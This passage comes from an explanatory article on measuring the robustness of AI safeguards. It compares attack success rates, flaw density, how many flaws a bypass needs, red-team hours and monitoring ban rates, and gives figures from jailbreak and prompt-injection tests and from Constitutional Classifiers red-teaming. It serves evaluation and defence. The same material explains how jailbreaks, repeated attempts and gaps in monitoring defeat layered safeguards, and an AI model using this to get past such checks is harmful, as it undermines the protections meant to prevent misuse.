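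The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied on Anthropic's internal report and didn't test the monitoring, so their opinion can't supply a value for *q*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. It is still telling that people who saw more of the evidence thought less of the monitoring. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had similarly warned that Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliable its monitoring was.

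METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because of limited capability. That also can't go into the count, since it isn't a layer and will disappear as models improve. An evaluator who added one to *k* for monitoring because METR agreed would be crediting a layer that did little to persuade METR.

A layer may also be missing without anybody noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it hadn't spotted earlier. A count based on a diagram of the safeguards would have included that classifier throughout the gap.

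An outsider who can't test the monitoring should report *k* both with and without it. If testers have found a bypass that uses two flaws, they could write "at most 2, or at most 3 if monitoring works as the developer describes". The ban formula's result should also be reported both ways, because it depends on *q*. If the developer puts *q* at 5% but it is really 0.5%, one account's chance of success is about 17% instead of 2%. If *q* is zero, a persistent attacker will eventually get through.

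With the developer's permission, a tester could measure how many attempts an account gets before it is banned, by using accounts the monitoring staff don't know about to send attacks that the classifiers block. Suppose 30 test accounts each continue until they are banned and get 20 attempts on average. If bans occur at random, the true average is probably between about 14 and 30. With a *p* of 0.001, an attacker's chance of success with one account would be between 1.4% and 3%. The developer could publish those numbers without revealing how the monitoring works.

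OpenAI tested its monitoring of internal use by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. This is useful evidence of improvement, but OpenAI could replay only the incidents it knew about. The test probably left out any that had escaped its earlier monitoring, and those matter most for estimating how much the monitoring misses.

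A safety case would be a natural place to publish such results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those other safety-critical industries use. In September 2026 OpenAI still called them an "aspirational north star". Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. An example of such a claim would be that an account that sends clearly harmful requests gets no more than 20 attempts on average.

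Outside evaluators' access is improving. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of their internal AI agents, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. These evaluators may be able to test monitoring that others can only read about.

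The public may still not see the results in full. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's report on how much AI speeds up the company's research, though METR could freely share its main conclusions. If the same happened with monitoring, readers would learn whether METR trusted the layer but would have no value of *q* for the formula.

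## Comparing the measure with attack success rates and red-team hours

Developers usually publish the success rate of an attack or the time experts needed to break the safeguards, and rarely publish a flaw density or a chaining requirement. The table compares all four measures on the same five questions.

| | Success rate of one attack | Flaw density | Chaining requirement (*k*) | Expert time or money to a first universal jailbreak |
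|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it predict an attacker's effort? | Only for that attack | For someone searching the same pool | Only with a density for each layer | For attackers of similar skill |
| Can testers estimate it? | Yes, cheaply | Yes, unless flaws are very rare | Usually only an upper limit | Yes, but one search gives a very rough figure |
| Does it show what to fix? | Which requests get through | Which techniques and subjects get through | Which shared flaws to repair first | Only the jailbreak found |
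| Can a developer game it? | Easily, by training on the attack | By training on the pool | By counting layers as if they were flaws | By hiring weak testers or limiting their access |
| Does it survive a better attacker? | No | No | The true value does, but the measured one may fall | No |

The measures overlap because testers calculate density from success rates, and both density and *k* affect how long an expert takes to jailbreak a model. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost to jailbreak, which is a version of the same measure in money instead of time.

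A developer can also make *k* look high by counting the steps an attacker must complete. OpenAI writes of its GPT-5.6 safeguards that severe harm "requires a chain of successful steps" and that it has placed barriers throughout the chain. This is a sensible design, but it doesn't show that an attacker needs several flaws, because *k* is still 1 if one jailbreak gets past every barrier.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

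*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. For a comparison to be fair, the two rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must measure it accurately. A medical trial would break the first condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

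Comparisons of jailbreaks often allow different numbers of attempts. An attack that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of succeeding at least once in *n* independent attempts, so a 1% success rate per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts and 98% over 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival. The study's own attack sampled 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one, while the rival got a single answer. The gap may therefore reflect the number of attempts more than the quality of the attacks.

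They also sent harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each without a jailbreak, using a setting that makes answers more random. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the jailbreak's apparent success came from repetition.

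The formula is correct only if every request is equally vulnerable. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts because one request in 100 always works and the others never do. After 100 attempts per request, the attacker has answers to only 1% of the requests. An average rate of 1% per attempt can lead to a success rate anywhere from 1% to 63% after 100 attempts, so testers have to measure the rate at the number of attempts they care about.

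OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or document to redirect an AI agent. With 15 attempts per scenario, Gray Swan's benchmark attacks succeeded at least once in 27.0% of scenarios for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The other rows of the table apply the formula to those two figures, assuming that every scenario is equally vulnerable.

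| Attempts per scenario | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (calculated) | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 15 (reported) | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| 100 (calculated) | 88% | 45% |
| 500 (calculated) | nearly 100% | 95% |

The calculated rates for 100 and 500 attempts are probably too high, because some scenarios are harder than others. But they show how the choice of *n* affects a comparison. Sol looks more than three times as vulnerable as Astra at 15 attempts and hardly more vulnerable at 500. In every row, an attacker needs about 3.5 times as many attempts against Astra as against Sol to have the same chance of success. That ratio summarizes the difference better than the success rate at any single number of attempts.

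#### Requests, judges and attackers

Some test sets include borderline requests or ones that a model is allowed to answer, and a high attack success rate on these is weak evidence that the model is unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities from an earlier study, which had reported success rates above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

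A less obvious problem is that the same judge can make different errors on different systems. Suppose two systems each give harmful answers to half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers the judge wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

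The second system looks much worse only because the judge flags more of its answers. This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer, an error they rarely made on other models. A tester who has checked the judge against human labels for each system can correct the figures:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

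For System 2 this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system, and for each kind of attack if the errors also differ by attack.

The attacker matters at least as much. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies accounted for most of the successes, while those that disguised the request in a fixed way almost always failed. McKenzie and colleagues' STACK study found an even larger difference in success between two attacks on layered defences.

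Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave such different results that either one alone could mislead a reader about how well the model resists attack. In the system card, Sol refused only 5.8% of one set of high-risk biology attacks. Yet none of the 1,500 candidates that Timm and colleagues tried was a universal jailbreak for it. OpenAI used prompts that its attacker models had written specifically to break GPT models, and it tested Sol without the model's classifiers. OpenAI also counted every unsafe answer, while a universal jailbreak has to work on at least 75% of requests in a domain.

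### What success rates are good for

Success rates are still useful for what software engineers call regression testing. A developer can run a fixed set of attacks on every new version of a model at little expense, and a sudden rise in the success rate shows that something has broken. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes checking that the company's safeguards still cover all the jailbreaks found in earlier testing. The system card reports no material regressions.

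Success rates can also measure improvement, but the choice of prompts can exaggerate it. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of a set of high-risk biology attacks, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the older models' low scores are expected, because the attacks were designed to jailbreak earlier models. A new model could do better partly because nobody had aimed the prompts at it. OpenAI also guarded against memorization by taking half the prompts from an attacker model it hadn't used to generate training data.

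When every system faces the same attacks and requests, success rates can also answer general questions, such as whether more capable models are harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checked this using results from a public competition. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that differences in scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in attack success. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

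### What red-team hours measure

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It reported that its experts took 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one leading model and more than 7 hours in another released six months later, roughly a 40-fold increase.

The two times come from different tasks, since the expert found and applied an already public flaw on the first model but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. If somebody published that jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes to break the second model too.

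The figure of 40 is also imprecise, because the length of any single search depends heavily on luck. If search times vary like random waiting times, one search of each model gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 1,600 for the true ratio. The need for a new jailbreak is better evidence of progress than the exact ratio, because it suggests that public jailbreaks no longer worked well enough.

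The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the result as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". AISI's own report says only that the two were leading systems, so they may have come from different developers. It also says that progress has been uneven and that some recent systems still fall to basic, widely available jailbreaks. The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends heavily on the type of harm. In a talk, Davies said one model took his team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. That 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the one between the two models six months apart.

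*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that Davies's team at the institute broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking tips. This result and the team's June work on Fable 5 can't be added to the biology comparison because both concerned hacking. The tips also may not have required a universal jailbreak. The six-hour result therefore doesn't mean that safeguards have weakened since the seven-hour test.

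#### Three ways to take seven hours

The time an expert takes to break a system depends on how common the flaws are, how many of them the attack needs and how skilled the expert is. Suppose an expert who can see which layer blocks each attempt makes 60 attempts an hour and breaks each of three invented systems in an average of 7 hours, or 420 attempts. The last two columns show how long a novice would take working at the same speed but picking candidates at random, and how long the same expert would take without any information about the layers.

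| System | Expert | Novice | Expert who can't see the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw, which 1 in 420 candidates hits | 7 hours | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| Three flaws in separate layers, each hit by 1 in 140 candidates | 7 hours | 7 hours | about 46,000 hours |
| One flaw, which 1 in 42,000 candidates hits, but the expert chooses 100 times better than chance | 7 hours | 700 hours | 7 hours |

A reader can't distinguish these systems from the 7 hours alone, although hiding which layer blocked a request would help only the second. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, which suggests that skill accounts for a good part of its results.

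Better tools also change how much a red team can do in an hour. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker who automates the search can make thousands of attempts in the time a person takes to make a few dozen, so an hour of expert work in 2026 may not be comparable with an hour in 2024.

Some developers report computing time instead. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and one measured part of the same work on GPT-6 Astra used about 200,000. Astra did not necessarily get less testing, since the smaller figure leaves out the attacker models and OpenAI's newer attackers use computing power more efficiently.

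These totals show how hard OpenAI looked, but not how much computing an attacker would need. Estimating that requires knowing how many jailbreaks the search found and how long it took to find them. The Astra searches found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI addressed, but the card doesn't give the number. It also reports that four outside firms found no jailbreak that met its criteria, even though they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. That result is hard to compare with AISI's without knowing how many hours the firms spent.

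### Hours and flaws for Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published both red-team hours and counts for its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a system with one classifier for prompts and another for answers, both trained on synthetic examples based on a list of permitted and forbidden content. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking it. The system needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which made it hard to deploy.

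In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared an updated version of that design with three newer ones. Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions and each of those answers met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer.

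| System | Red-team queries | High-risk attacks found | Attacks per million queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, with the second checking only what the first flags | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

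The number of attacks per million queries is close to a flaw density, with the testers' own ideas as the pool.

The final system has the lowest rate, but the evidence for the ranking is limited. If that system were as weak as the first one in the table, testers would find about four high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Its differences from the second and third systems could easily be due to chance.

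Red-team hours rank the systems differently. Four attacks got the first system to answer all eight questions, and they took 27 hours on average to find. Only one attack did this to the second system, and it took 100 hours to find. Nobody found such an attack on the final system, but its single high-risk attack took 30 hours. A reader who looked only at the time per discovery might prefer the second system.

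The final system also shows that testers can report hours in two very different ways. The person who found the high-risk attack needed 30 hours, but all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The 30 hours leave out the time spent by everyone who failed, so an attacker about as skilled as the average tester should expect to need closer to 1,736 hours.

More skilled attackers did better. None of the paid testers found an attack that made the third system answer all eight questions in detail. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

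The share of production traffic refused fell from 0.38% in the 2025 system to 0.05% in the final one. But the updated version of the older design refused 0.073%, so most of the fall came before the newer designs. The final system refused slightly more than the two before it. Its clearest advantage is that its classifiers need 3.5% of the computing that the updated older design needs.

### A reporting template

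A report on a safeguard stack should give each figure with the details needed for comparison. The template below is filled in for an invented chatbot with an input classifier, refusal training and an output classifier. Its testers tried each candidate attack on one randomly chosen request.

| Item | Entry for the invented system |
|---|---|
| Version and dates | Version 3.1, tested November 2–20, 2026, with all three layers on |
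| Full bypass | An answer about chemical weapons with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's |
| Requests | 200, all checked by two chemists |
| Judge | A language model that misses 10% of this system's harmful answers; people checked every apparent success |
| Success rate of the best-known public jailbreak | 1.2% per attempt; 7% of requests answered within 10 attempts |
| Flaw density | 4 of 2,000 random candidates, or 0.2% (95% interval 0.05% to 0.5%) |
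| Candidates missed by each layer | Input classifier 60, refusal training 200, output classifier 80 |
| Candidates missed by all three | 4, compared with 0.24 expected if the layers were independent |
| Chaining requirement | *k* = 1, because one gap in the training data caused three of the four bypasses; the fourth needed two flaws |
| Expert effort | Three testers, 120 hours in total; one found a universal jailbreak after 22 hours, using the same gap |
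| Monitoring | Bans accounts after 25 attempts on average; acts after the answer, so not counted in *k* |
| After repairing the gap | *k* is at most 2; 1 of 2,000 fresh candidates works, compared with 5 on the old version; no universal jailbreak in another 120 hours |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.4% before the repair, 0.5% after |
| Not tested | Images, languages other than English, automated attacks that adapt to replies |

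The tester could also rate the universal jailbreak's severity on Anthropic's draft CJS scale, but that rating can't replace any of these rows.

The row about the judge matters because full bypasses are rare in this test. An automated judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would have reported about 20 false successes among the 2,000 candidates, making the four real ones hard to pick out. People therefore have to check each apparent success before calculating a density.

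A developer advertising this system could quote the 1.2% success rate, which doesn't reveal the shared flaw. The rows on separate layers reveal it by showing that bypasses were about 17 times as common as they would be if the layers failed independently. Filling in those rows requires the developer's cooperation, so an outside tester might have to leave them blank.

The repair probably worked, but the drop from five successful candidates to one is weak evidence by itself. If the repair had made no difference and the six successes had been split at random between the two versions, the new version would have had one or none about 11% of the time. The stronger evidence is that the three bypasses that relied on the gap now fail at every layer. A buyer should next ask for a test with adaptive attacks, since those were the most effective against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.
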